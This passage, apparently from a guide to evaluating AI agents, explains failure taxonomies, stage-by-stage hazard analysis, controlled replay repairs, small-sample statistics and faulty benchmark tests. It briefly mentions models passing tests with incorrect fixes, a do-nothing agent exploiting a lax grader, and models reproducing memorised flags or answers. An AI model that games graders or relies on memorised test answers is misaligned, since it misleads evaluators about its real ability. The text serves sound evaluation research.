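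The single label also means that some runs that reached the step limit are counted under other failure types. EuroLLM-9B reached the limit in 58% of its runs. Even if all of its successes were among those runs, at least 53% of its failures must have reached the limit too. Ranaldi and colleagues label only 43% of its failures as step-limit failures, so at least one failure in ten reached the limit but has a different label.

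Allowing several labels keeps this information, but the percentages then add up to more than 100%, and a label doesn't show whether the mistake mattered. Barke and colleagues try to avoid both problems by assigning one type to the step that caused the failure, using a checklist for unclear cases. Their labels are easier to interpret but depend on finding the right step, which is often difficult. *Ask Your Advisor* reports a main type for each failed run and lists the other types separately.

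### The same list on different benchmarks

The mix of failures can change with the benchmark even when the list of failure types stays the same. In *Ask Your Advisor*, verification failures were common on SWE-bench in every condition. When the agent didn't choose when to consult the advisor, many failures also came from ignoring the advice. Communication failures were less prominent on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some MAST failure types can occur only when agents communicate, so adding an advisor creates new ways to fail.

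In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven benchmarks with 15 models in a shared harness, for a total of more than 400,000 runs. They built their list of failure types by combining categories from earlier benchmarks with patterns in their own records, and used models to help assign the types. They report that the models' failure profiles depend on the task, even in the same harness.

Changing the harness can also nearly eliminate a type of failure. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a very old model, scored 36.7% on a set of database tasks in the original harness and 63.3% in UniACE's. Based on the records, most of the gain seems to have come from fewer parsing failures, because the new harness accepts structured tool calls instead of commands written as text. A chart of failures in the original harness would have made formatting errors look like a weakness of the model, though much of the problem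 was the format it had to use.

### Types that repeat the score

Some failure types are so close to the benchmark's definition of failure that they add little information. *DynamicMCPBench*, which tests agents on tools such as databases and web services, counts a run as failed if any required effect is missing.

If an evaluator assigned a type called "incomplete work" whenever a required effect was missing, nearly every failed run would have that type. The share of all runs with this type would then fall almost exactly as the success rate rose, because the two figures measure nearly the same thing.

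A strong correlation can arise even if the type covers only half of the failures. Suppose it makes up half of every model's failures. Models that succeed in 50%, 30% and 10% of their runs would have it in 25%, 35% and 45% of their runs. The correlation with success is exactly −1, even though the type's share of failures is the same for each model. To see whether weaker models are especially prone to a mistake, an evaluator has to compare its share among failed runs only.

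The recorded failures also need checking. Human annotators reviewed 750 DynamicMCPBench results from one model and agreed with the automatic grader on 74% of them. They agreed with about 95% of its passes, so most of the disagreement was about failures. These figures imply that the annotators disagreed with at least a quarter of the failures the grader recorded.

The way the benchmark runs its tools could explain some of this. It replays recorded tool results to give every model the same conditions. If an agent makes a reasonable call that is not in the recording, it gets an error, and a run that takes a completely new route fails. Someone labelling the run might call this a tool-use mistake. The tasks can also be faulty. In 104 of the 750, the run used to create the task did not reliably meet the task's own requirements. These tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the others to be failed by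 every model.

### Without the list of labels

Models normally label failures by choosing from a list. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested how much the list helps. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 400 short, artificial records and the correct label for each. Eight other models read the records with the list and chose a label for each. They also read them without the list and described the mistake in their own words. Software then matched each description to a label, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose when no wording matched.

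All eight models agreed with the intended labels less often without the list, by 14 to 40 points. These are five of them:

| Model | With the list | Without the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.0% | 56.9% | 38.1 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 94.3% | 54.2% | 40.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.5% | 61.3% | 27.2 points |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 81.8% | 61.5% | 20.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 68.6% | 53.8% | 14.8 points |

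The order changes as well. Haiku 4.5 is ahead of Sonnet 4.6 with the list and behind it without.

The drop of 14 to 40 points may overstate how much less well the models understood the mistakes, because a correct description in different words can end up under the wrong label. If an agent emails the wrong person because it misread a contact list, "wrong argument" and "misread observation" both fit. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that the matching step misplaces 3% to 5% of descriptions, but they have not checked this by hand, and nobody has checked the 400 intended labels against human judgement. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, and it may differ on real records.

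The experiment still gives reason for caution about machine-labelled charts. High agreement can come partly from the list narrowing the choices, so it doesn't prove that the model would have found the same problem without the list. A model also has difficulty reporting a problem missing from its list. Mazaheri and Mazaheri adapted their list from Barke and colleagues, but it lacks their type for system failures, such as a tool that can't be reached. A model using the adapted list might blame the agent for an outage, much as annotators blamed agents in runs that ended in a content-filter crash.

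Even with a list of failure types, fine distinctions are difficult. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had models label full records of debates between models. The labeling models could sometimes identify the broad category but were much worse at specific types, especially when they had to judge whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three further models the same final responses, correct answers and failure definitions, and found that they could still disagree about the type. Their task was probably harder because they did not see the full record.

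### Reading the records by hand

Reading failed runs by hand can reveal types of failure that a predefined list leaves out. Ranaldi and colleagues read 400 failed WorldBench runs and grouped them into six patterns, which differ from the five types in their main chart.

| Pattern | English tasks | Tasks in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file with a similar name to the right one | 27.1% | 22.8% |
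| Rereads the same file without acting | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Uses the command line when a safer tool is available | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| Writes dates or numbers in another country's format | 6.8% | 21.4% |
| Stops after finishing only part of the task | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Gives an action in an invalid format | 10.2% | 9.1% |

The fourth pattern, format mistakes, helps explain why agents do worse outside English. In the main chart, an Italian document with an American date could only count as wrong output. Averaged over the nine models, 64% of runs fail on English tasks and 71% on the others. If the 400 records are representative within each group, format mistakes account for about 4% of all English runs and 15% of the others. That difference of about 11 points is larger than the 7-point gap in failure rates, though the comparison isn't exact because each language has its own tasks.

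The overall percentages depend on which records the researchers chose to read. The published shares imply that about 42% of the 400 records came from English tasks, which make up only a quarter of the benchmark. Ranaldi and colleagues put format errors at 15.2% of failures overall, but weighting each group by its actual number of failures gives about 18%. They also report no measure of agreement between readers for these patterns, so another reader might have sorted the failures differently.

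A small manual study is good evidence that a failure pattern exists and can suggest why agents fail, but it is weaker evidence of how common the pattern is. Machine labelling can cover enough runs to estimate frequencies if people check a random sample from the same benchmark and report the labelling errors for each failure type. Without that check, labelling more runs only makes the estimate look precise, because the labeller can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

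Such a check is practical at the pace of Barke and colleagues, who spent 62.5 hours annotating 170 records, or about 22 minutes each. At that rate, one person could check 40 records in about 15 hours, while reading all 310 in the ITBench study would take about 114 hours.

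## Does fixing the weakest stage raise the overall score?

A hazard profile suggests which stage of an agent to repair first, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much the repair would raise the overall score. Testing that estimate requires making a change and running the agent again.

### The best case

A stage with hazard h contributes a factor of 1 − h to the success rate. If a repair removes that hazard completely and the later hazards stay the same, the factor becomes 1:

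new success rate = old success rate × 1/(1 − h)

Agents X and Y from the four-stage example both succeed in 40% of runs. Agent X fails in half of the runs that reach stage 2 (a hazard of 50%), so perfecting that stage would double its success rate to 80%. Agent Y's stage 2 hazard is 21%, so the same repair would raise its success rate to only about 51%. Lowering a stage's hazard from h to g multiplies the success rate by (1 − g)/(1 − h), so halving Agent X's stage 2 hazard would raise its success rate to 60%.

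Perfecting one stage may raise the overall score only modestly, or not at all. In FDE-Bench, the software deployment benchmark, 35% of failures happen at readiness. Perfecting that stage would raise the success rate from 67% to about 76%, which removes only 28% of the failures, because some of the runs that now fail at readiness would fail later checks. In ClinLens, the benchmark of hospital records, perfecting the episode stage would multiply the success rate by 15, but the current rate is zero, so it would stay at zero.

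### Why the real gain can be smaller or larger

The formula assumes that rescued runs do as well at later stages as the runs that got there unaided. For Agent X, that means 40 of the 45 rescued runs succeed, which raises the success rate to 80%. But the runs that failed at stage 2 were probably on harder tasks. If only 18 of the 45 get through the later stages, the success rate rises to 58%. The repair may also use up time or tokens that the agent needs later.

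The gain can also be larger than predicted, because a run can pass a checkpoint with poor work that causes a failure at a later stage. If better work at stage 2 also halved Agent Y's hazards at stages 3 and 4, its success rate would rise to 65%, not the predicted 51%.

The hazard profile looks the same in all these cases, so researchers test repairs, mainly by supplying a correct intermediate result, starting a run at a later point, relaxing one limit on the agent's resources, or replaying a run with one step corrected.

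### Correct intermediate results and later starts

*Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) illustrates the first design with questions about a software product. To answer a question, a language model has to recall the relevant facts, reason from them to a conclusion, and write the answer. The evaluator tests the model with no help, then with the correct facts in the prompt, then with the correct conclusion. The gain from supplying the facts measures how much the model loses through poor recall, and the further gain from supplying the conclusion measures how much it loses through poor reasoning. Any remaining errors come from writing the answer.

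The gains can be large. In *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026), which tests models on sets of images rather than on agent tasks, supplying one verified intermediate result raised accuracy by an average of 54.6 percentage points. The gain was 36.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 75.0 for the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. The choice of result mattered, since accuracy was 60.6 points higher with this one than with a different one.

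*ChainSWE* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. Each task is a chain of bugs in one project. In one mode, the agent starts each bug from code with correct fixes for all the earlier ones, and in another, it starts from the code its own earlier attempts produced. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, success per bug was 58.9% in the first mode and 36.5% in the second, and the inherited code accounted for 48% of failures on later bugs. Correct early work therefore helped later work. But the 36.5% includes bugs that came after a failed repair, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from poor repairs that had passed their tests.

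Even after a realistic repair, the agent may not produce a result as good as the evaluator's, so the gain is closer to an upper limit on the improvement than to a prediction of it.

Starting the agent partway through a run is similar, except that it inherits all the work up to that point. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a version for tasks that an agent completes in 20% to 80% of runs. The evaluator puts part of an earlier successful or failed run into the prompt, either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. If agents still fail after inheriting almost all of a successful run, the final steps are themselves hard. If inheriting one step from a failed run is enough to lower the success rate, the failures begin early in the run.

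The history a new run inherits has to match its environment. If an agent deleted a file and the evaluator corrects the record without restoring the file, the new run starts from a situation that could not have occurred.

### Reveree: stages, shortcuts and larger budgets

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined a stage breakdown with tests of the agents' resource limits. The task is reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does, usually from its compiled form without the source code. Each of the 88 challenges hides a secret string called a flag, and a run succeeds if the agent submits it. Of the challenges, 27 come from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and 61 come from the harder NYU-CTF. The study ran nine Claude and GPT-5 models in the same harness and tested four of them with all four prompting strategies.

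Fixed rules detect stages that leave a trace in the record, such as writing a program to find the flag. A language model judges the stages that require understanding, without seeing whether the run succeeded. It agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 judgements. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, whether or not they had reached the earlier ones.

| Stage | NYU-CTF, solved | NYU-CTF, unsolved | picoCTF, solved | picoCTF, unsolved |
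|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the file type and protections | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Expose the program's structure | 64% | 82% | 6% | 36% |
| Understand the control flow | 54% | 54% | 67% | 82% |
| Recognise the main algorithm | 76% | 46% | 77% | 95% |
| Name the algorithm | 44% | 21% | 41% | 69% |
| State the conditions a valid input must meet | 49% | 19% | 59% | 80% |
| Build a solver | 81% | 54% | 71% | 92% |
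| Submit the correct flag | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On NYU-CTF, agents understand the control flow equally often in solved and unsolved runs, but they recognise the algorithm 30 points more often in solved runs. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is comprehension, not the early survey or the final scripting. Agents also build a solver 27 points more often in solved runs, but this gap may follow from the earlier one, since an agent that has not understood a program has little to build a solver from. The comparison also mixes challenges of different difficulty, and solved runs probably come more often from programs whose algorithms are easy to recognise.

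On picoCTF, unsolved runs reached more of the analysis stages than solved ones. Only 6% of solved runs exposed the program's structure with a disassembler or similar tool. Many of these challenges are easy and come with source code, so the agent may not need that stage. Some agents may also have remembered the answer. Given only the challenge descriptions, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the 27 picoCTF flags (7.4%) exactly. Some stages marked as skipped may also have been reached, because in six of the seven disagreements with the expert, the judging model had failed to credit a stage.

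The repair formula can't be used when agents can skip a stage and still succeed. Even on NYU-CTF, about half of the solved runs got the flag without credit for stating the input conditions. That stage isn't required, so its failure rate doesn't limit the success rate as the formula assumes.

The researchers then tested whether agents were failing for lack of resources. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ended when the agent used up its budget, 25% when it gave up, and 19% when it reached the cap on planning rounds. For each cause, they had the agent retry challenges from runs that had ended that way, with the limit relaxed. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

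| Model | Change | Failures retried | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Prompt to persist | 47 | 7 (15%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Prompt to persist, and no giving up | 41 | 4 (10%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 28 | 4 (14%) |
| GPT-5 | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| GPT-5 | Planning rounds raised from 30 to 50 | 9 | 1 (11%) |

Most of the other runs used up the larger allowance or hit the next limit. GPT-5.3 Codex stopped giving up but ran out of rounds, and GPT-5, when given more rounds, ran out of budget. Removing one cause of failure exposed another, and the repair formula does not account for this.

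Benkraouda and colleagues take the low rescue rates as a sign that the agents lack competence rather than resources. The results do suggest that modestly larger limits help little. Researchers could test directly whether comprehension is the bottleneck by telling the agent which algorithm the program uses and seeing whether it then finds the flag.

### Why reruns need a control group

Each agent had only one attempt at each challenge under each set of conditions, so some of the rescued runs might have succeeded on a second try with the old limits. Suppose an agent has a 12% chance of completing each of 100 hard tasks. It will fail about 88 of them, and if it tries those again with nothing changed, it will complete about 11, a rescue rate of 12%. Reveree's rescue rates could be entirely due to this kind of luck, which would strengthen its case against a resource limit as the cause of failure.

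Retrying only the failed tasks biases the result in favour of the change, because no success can turn into a failure. Comparing two full sets of runs avoids this bias. Reveree compared prompting strategies this way on NYU-CTF. ReAct, in which the agent writes out its reasoning before each action, beat the default prompt for all four models tested. The gains ranged from 1.7 to 11.9 points, or 3% to 18% of each model's failures. The figure for any one model is rough, because it rests on single attempts at about 60 challenges. But changing the prompt seems to have helped at least as much as raising the limits, so some of what looks like a lack of competence may depend on how the agent works.

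When researchers retry only the failed runs, they need a control group of failed runs that are retried without the repair. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks, up to three fresh attempts repaired at most 6.9% of the failures, even when the system got feedback on its failed answer. One targeted correction partway through the original run repaired 20.1%. Single plain reruns reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, but most of the rest failed in another way, so a rerun that avoids the original mistake may still not solve the task.

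### Replaying a run with one step corrected

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) restored a system to the point just before a step that contained a local error and let it continue from there, once with the original step as a control and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each row covers 50 failed runs.

| System and benchmark | Rescued with the original step | Rescued with the corrected step | Difference in points (95% interval) |
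|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

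On GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems, 49% of the corrected runs succeeded, compared with 42% of the control runs, which had no correction. Without the control, the 49% would look like one of the best results in the table.

The four clear gains are all on exam or competition questions. On such questions, a correction from a strong model may come close to giving the answer, so the gains could partly measure Gemini's ability. The correction had no clear effect on GAIA and BrowseComp-Plus, the two benchmarks that require research with tools. The researchers also replayed successful Magentic-One runs with the original step, and only 37% succeeded again.

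Canale and Soulis (2026) used a similar control in *ReplayRCA* to compare how well 13 models repair failed runs. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds and send e-mails. A model reads the failed run and replaces one action, and the original agent then continues five times. The model's score is the success rate of these five runs minus that of five replays that keep the original action at the same step. The comparison includes only failures that agents repeated consistently, 62 in total, and excludes runs that had exhausted their step limit.

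The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was 32.3. None of the differences between models was significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. For five of the 62 failures, no model found a correction that ever worked.

The control has to start at the same step as the correction, because the chance of recovery changes during a run. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete e-mail. It succeeded in one of five attempts with the original e-mail, and in four or five of five with each of nine models' rewrites. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The agent succeeded in three of five attempts with the original refund, and in none of five with the changed one.

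*AgentDebug*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, finds the root error behind a failure and gives the agent feedback for a new attempt. It reports a 26% relative improvement in task success across household tasks, research questions and online shopping. That would raise a success rate from 50% to 63%, or from 10% to 12.6%. Some of this gain could come from the new attempt alone, so the right comparison is with other methods that also get one. Its follow-up, *AgentDebugX*, makes this comparison. In a single rerun it repaired 13 of 73 failed GAIA tasks, while three self-correction methods each repaired 4 to 6. Overall accuracy rose from 55.8% to 63.6%, but the diagnosis can account for only seven to nine of the 13 repairs.

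A replay is informative only if it restores the original situation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* tested this at 24 points in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Five restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tool failure rate was 5%, and at 20 points when it was 20%, because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. The final scores didn't change, so an evaluator who checked only the scores, or only compared the copies, would have missed the problem.

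### Choosing a repair

A table of failures shows how many runs a repair could rescue, and a controlled intervention measures how many it actually rescues. The best place to repair a run may not be where it went wrong. In ReplayRCA, GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step to correct, on 87% of the failures, but its corrections ranked eighth. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43.

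An intervention can also show what kind of help is useful at a stage, as the robot experiments with exact positions and resets did. The result applies to the agent, tasks and change that the researchers tested. A developer can use the formula to rule out repairs that would raise the score only slightly even in the best case, then test the most promising one on a full set of tasks and run the unchanged agent the same number of times for comparison.

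## How far can the numbers in a breakdown be trusted?

A developer choosing which stage to repair may be relying on a hazard estimated from a few dozen runs. With so few runs, one stage can look worse by chance than another that is equally hard. A faulty test can also make a stage look worse, and extra runs will not correct that error.

### Small counts

Suppose 20 runs reach a stage and 4 of them fail there. The observed hazard is 20%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. If an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. This one uses Wilson's formula:

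(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler and more common formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2% to 38% in this case. That formula breaks down when none of the 20 runs fails, because it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the true hazard were certainly zero. Wilson's interval for the same result is 0% to 16%.

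*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that, with 100 results, the simpler formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares many methods, also recommends Wilson's for pass-or-fail data. The simpler formula works well with thousands of results, but a single stage or category rarely has that many.

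Late stages usually have the fewest runs and so the widest intervals. For the fixed chain in the robot missions, the interval for the hazard is 63% to 76% at the first stage, which had 174 attempts, and 49% to 94% at the last, which had 10. It is unclear from these counts which stage had the higher hazard.

### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a difference between two agents that perform equally well. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A breakdown into five stages and eight categories has 40 cells, and with one independent test per cell the chance rises to 87%.

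The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each p-value has to be below 0.0025, so a difference has to be about 3 standard errors from zero instead of 2. Holm's correction is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its threshold. Both corrections keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but they also make it easier to miss a real difference.

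A correction for multiple comparisons is only meaningful if the evaluator counts every comparison, including those that looked uninteresting. *HSPR* (2026), a study of software-agent benchmarks, applies Holm's method to a stated set of 16 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models, which makes 15 pairs before any breakdown by stage or category.

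Choosing the comparison in advance avoids most of this problem. If a developer improves an agent's search tool and predicts before testing that the hazard at "finding the fault" will fall, that is the only comparison, and the ordinary 5% threshold applies. Any other pattern in the table is tentative until it is checked on new runs.

Estimating the worst cell's failure rate also requires new runs. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time in each of five categories, and each category has 20 runs. The category that happens to look worst will show a failure rate of about 31% on average. It will probably look better on a second set of runs, even if the agent hasn't changed.

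### Repeated runs of one task

Running each task several times provides much less information about how an agent will perform on new tasks than the number of runs suggests. For example, if an agent always fails a certain task, a fifth run adds almost no information beyond the first.

The within-task correlation, also called the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. With n tasks, T runs of each and a correlation of ρ, the runs carry as much information as

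nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 40 tasks with 5 runs each and a correlation of 0.7, that is 200/3.8, or about 53. Even an unlimited number of runs on these 40 tasks would be worth only 57 independent ones.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, with up to 64 runs per question. At those values, the 200 runs would be worth between about 90 and 49 independent runs. They recommend spending a fixed budget on as many different tasks as possible before repeating any. In their example, 4 runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10. However, their formula for confidence intervals treats every run as independent, so it should not be used with repeated runs.

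The right standard error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the agent in the 40-task example succeeds half the time, treating all 200 runs as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The correct figure is 6.9 points for predicting success on new tasks of the same kind. It falls to 1.9 points for predicting the agent's average on these same 40 tasks, because their difficulty is fixed and the only variation left is in how the agent performs from run to run.

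Scores can still vary a lot between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even with the sampling temperature set to zero. If results on individual tasks vary as much in a subset of 25 of the 500 tasks, the standard deviation of the subset's score would be about 7 points.

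In a hazard profile, the 20 runs that reach a late stage might come from only four tasks, so it helps to report the number of tasks as well as runs. The correlation may also differ from stage to stage. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates it for all runs and again for only those that clear a first hurdle, and warns that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the estimate.

### Resampling, pairing and pooling

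Resampling by task gives an interval that allows for this correlation. With 40 tasks, a program draws 40 at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the hazard profile from all the runs of the drawn tasks. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results for each stage.

This assumes that the tasks are independent and that there are enough of them. If several tasks come from one template, as in ClinLens, the program should draw whole templates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the same purpose. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that this formula gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few results, and that a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group did better. Resampling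 ten tasks would have a similar weakness.

Pairing uses the shared tasks to make comparisons between agents more precise. In this invented example, two agents attempt the same 100 tasks once each:

| | Agent B succeeds | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds | 48 | 14 |
| Agent A fails | 4 | 34 |

Agent A leads Agent B by 62% to 52% on the same 100 tasks. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the interval for the difference runs from −4 to 24 points, so the agents could be equal. But the agents had the same result on 82 tasks, and of the other 18, Agent A succeeded on 14 and Agent B on 4. An interval based on the difference for each task runs from 2 to 18 points. Pairing the results by task in this way helps when both agents tend to find the same tasks hard. For a late stage, the paired comparison can use only the tasks on which both agents reached that stage.

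Partial pooling helps with slices that are too small to measure well on their own. It pulls each slice's rate towards the overall mean, and pulls small slices hardest. A simple version is

estimated rate = (failures + mR) / (n + m)

where R is the overall failure rate, n is the number of runs in the slice, and m sets the strength of the pull. Suppose R is 20% and m is 20. A slice with 4 failures in 5 runs moves from 80% to 32%, while one with 80 failures in 100 runs moves only to 70%. In practice, a statistical model estimates m from the data, and m is smaller if the slices really differ a lot. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model of this kind to steady the estimates for tasks with few questions.

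Partial pooling assumes that the slices are similar enough for results from one to help estimate another, and that nothing known in advance sets one apart. That is plausible for customer-service categories, but not for the food-ordering agent, whose out-of-scope filter was broken. Four of the 11 tests in the out-of-scope slice failed, and no tests in other slices did. With m at 20, partial pooling would reduce that slice's estimated failure rate from 36% to 14%, even though the tests give the same result every time and the fault is certain. Pooling different stages of a task is also hard to justify, because opening a file and repairing it are different kinds of work. Pooling one stage's hazard across categories makes more sense.

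### Faulty tests

None of these methods helps if the test is wrong. The best-known recent example is SWE-benchVerified, whose 500 problems had already passed a review by software engineers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of them. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked the faults they found.

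The audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't specify. One description specifies a single bug fix, but the tests also check for two other bugs that the original developers fixed at the same time. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

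The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Models fail when tests reject correct solutions, so problems with such tests were much more likely to be in the sample. OpenAI found faults in about 82 of the 138 problems it audited, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362. But o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject most correct solutions.

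The sample is also of little use for finding tests that are too easy, because models tend to pass those. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that roughly 30% of the tasks are broken. This estimate applies to the whole public set because the filter covered every task, but it misses any faults in tasks the filter did not flag.

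Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so they must pass at least a quarter of the tasks judged broken. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and in others a model may guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a later version of the software that contained the required parameter.

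### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such faults. One part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Another covers outcome validity, meaning that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The third covers reporting, including whether the developers disclose known faults and statistical uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting.

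On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the grader checked only that the database was unchanged. A breakdown by category would have revealed this problem, because the agent that did nothing passes all of those tasks and no others.

Faults in a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. A breakdown by application would have made this look like a weakness in using browsers.

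The checklist is more useful for finding faults than for ranking benchmarks, because each check counts for one point no matter how much the fault changes the scores. These assessments date from 2025, and some of the benchmarks may have changed since.

### Infrastructure faults

A run can also fail because of the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same model and harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six levels of memory and processor limits. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than under the strictest ones.

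Most of that gain came from approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out, rather than from fewer crashes. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose faster than errors fell, because agents could install large packages and run heavier programs.

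In one task, some models first install a standard set of data-science packages. When memory is tightly limited, they run out before writing any of the solution. A hazard profile would record this as a failure at the first stage, and a breakdown by category could show a weakness in data science. Evaluators should report these errors separately, like the provider crashes in Who&When, and use the same limits for every agent they compare. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the settings are documented and matched.

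Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method to reset its limits, and its maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. Agents must now be run again when the first part of the version number changes, but saved results only need regrading when just the second part changes. If a category's score falls between versions with different first numbers, the changed tasks or limits may be the cause.

### Why faults gather among the last failures

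As agents improve, they solve more of the sound tasks but still fail many of the faulty ones, so faulty tasks can make up a larger share of their failures. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 5 of which reject every correct solution. An agent that fails 45 of the sound tasks has 50 failures, and faulty tasks account for 10% of them. A better agent that fails only 5 sound tasks has 10 failures, and faulty tasks account for half.

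If the faulty tests all belong to one stage or category, that part of the benchmark will look more and more like the agents' main weakness as agents improve. Its failure rate will stop falling once only the faulty tasks are left unsolved.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that label errors and ambiguous questions explained more than half of the models' failures in most of the older question-and-answer tests it examined. The rest were real mistakes, some of which followed previously unnoticed patterns, so it would be wrong to dismiss the last remaining failures as noise. Ambiguous tasks are harder to repair than errors in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes questions that have no single best answer to put in the key, because they have duplicate options or their answers depend on a convention.

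Before calling a stage the bottleneck, an evaluator can read the failures that all the strongest agents share at that stage, since these are the most likely to come from a bad test. The evaluator should also check some of the passes, because tests that are too easy produce no failures to read.

### Optimising for the checkpoints

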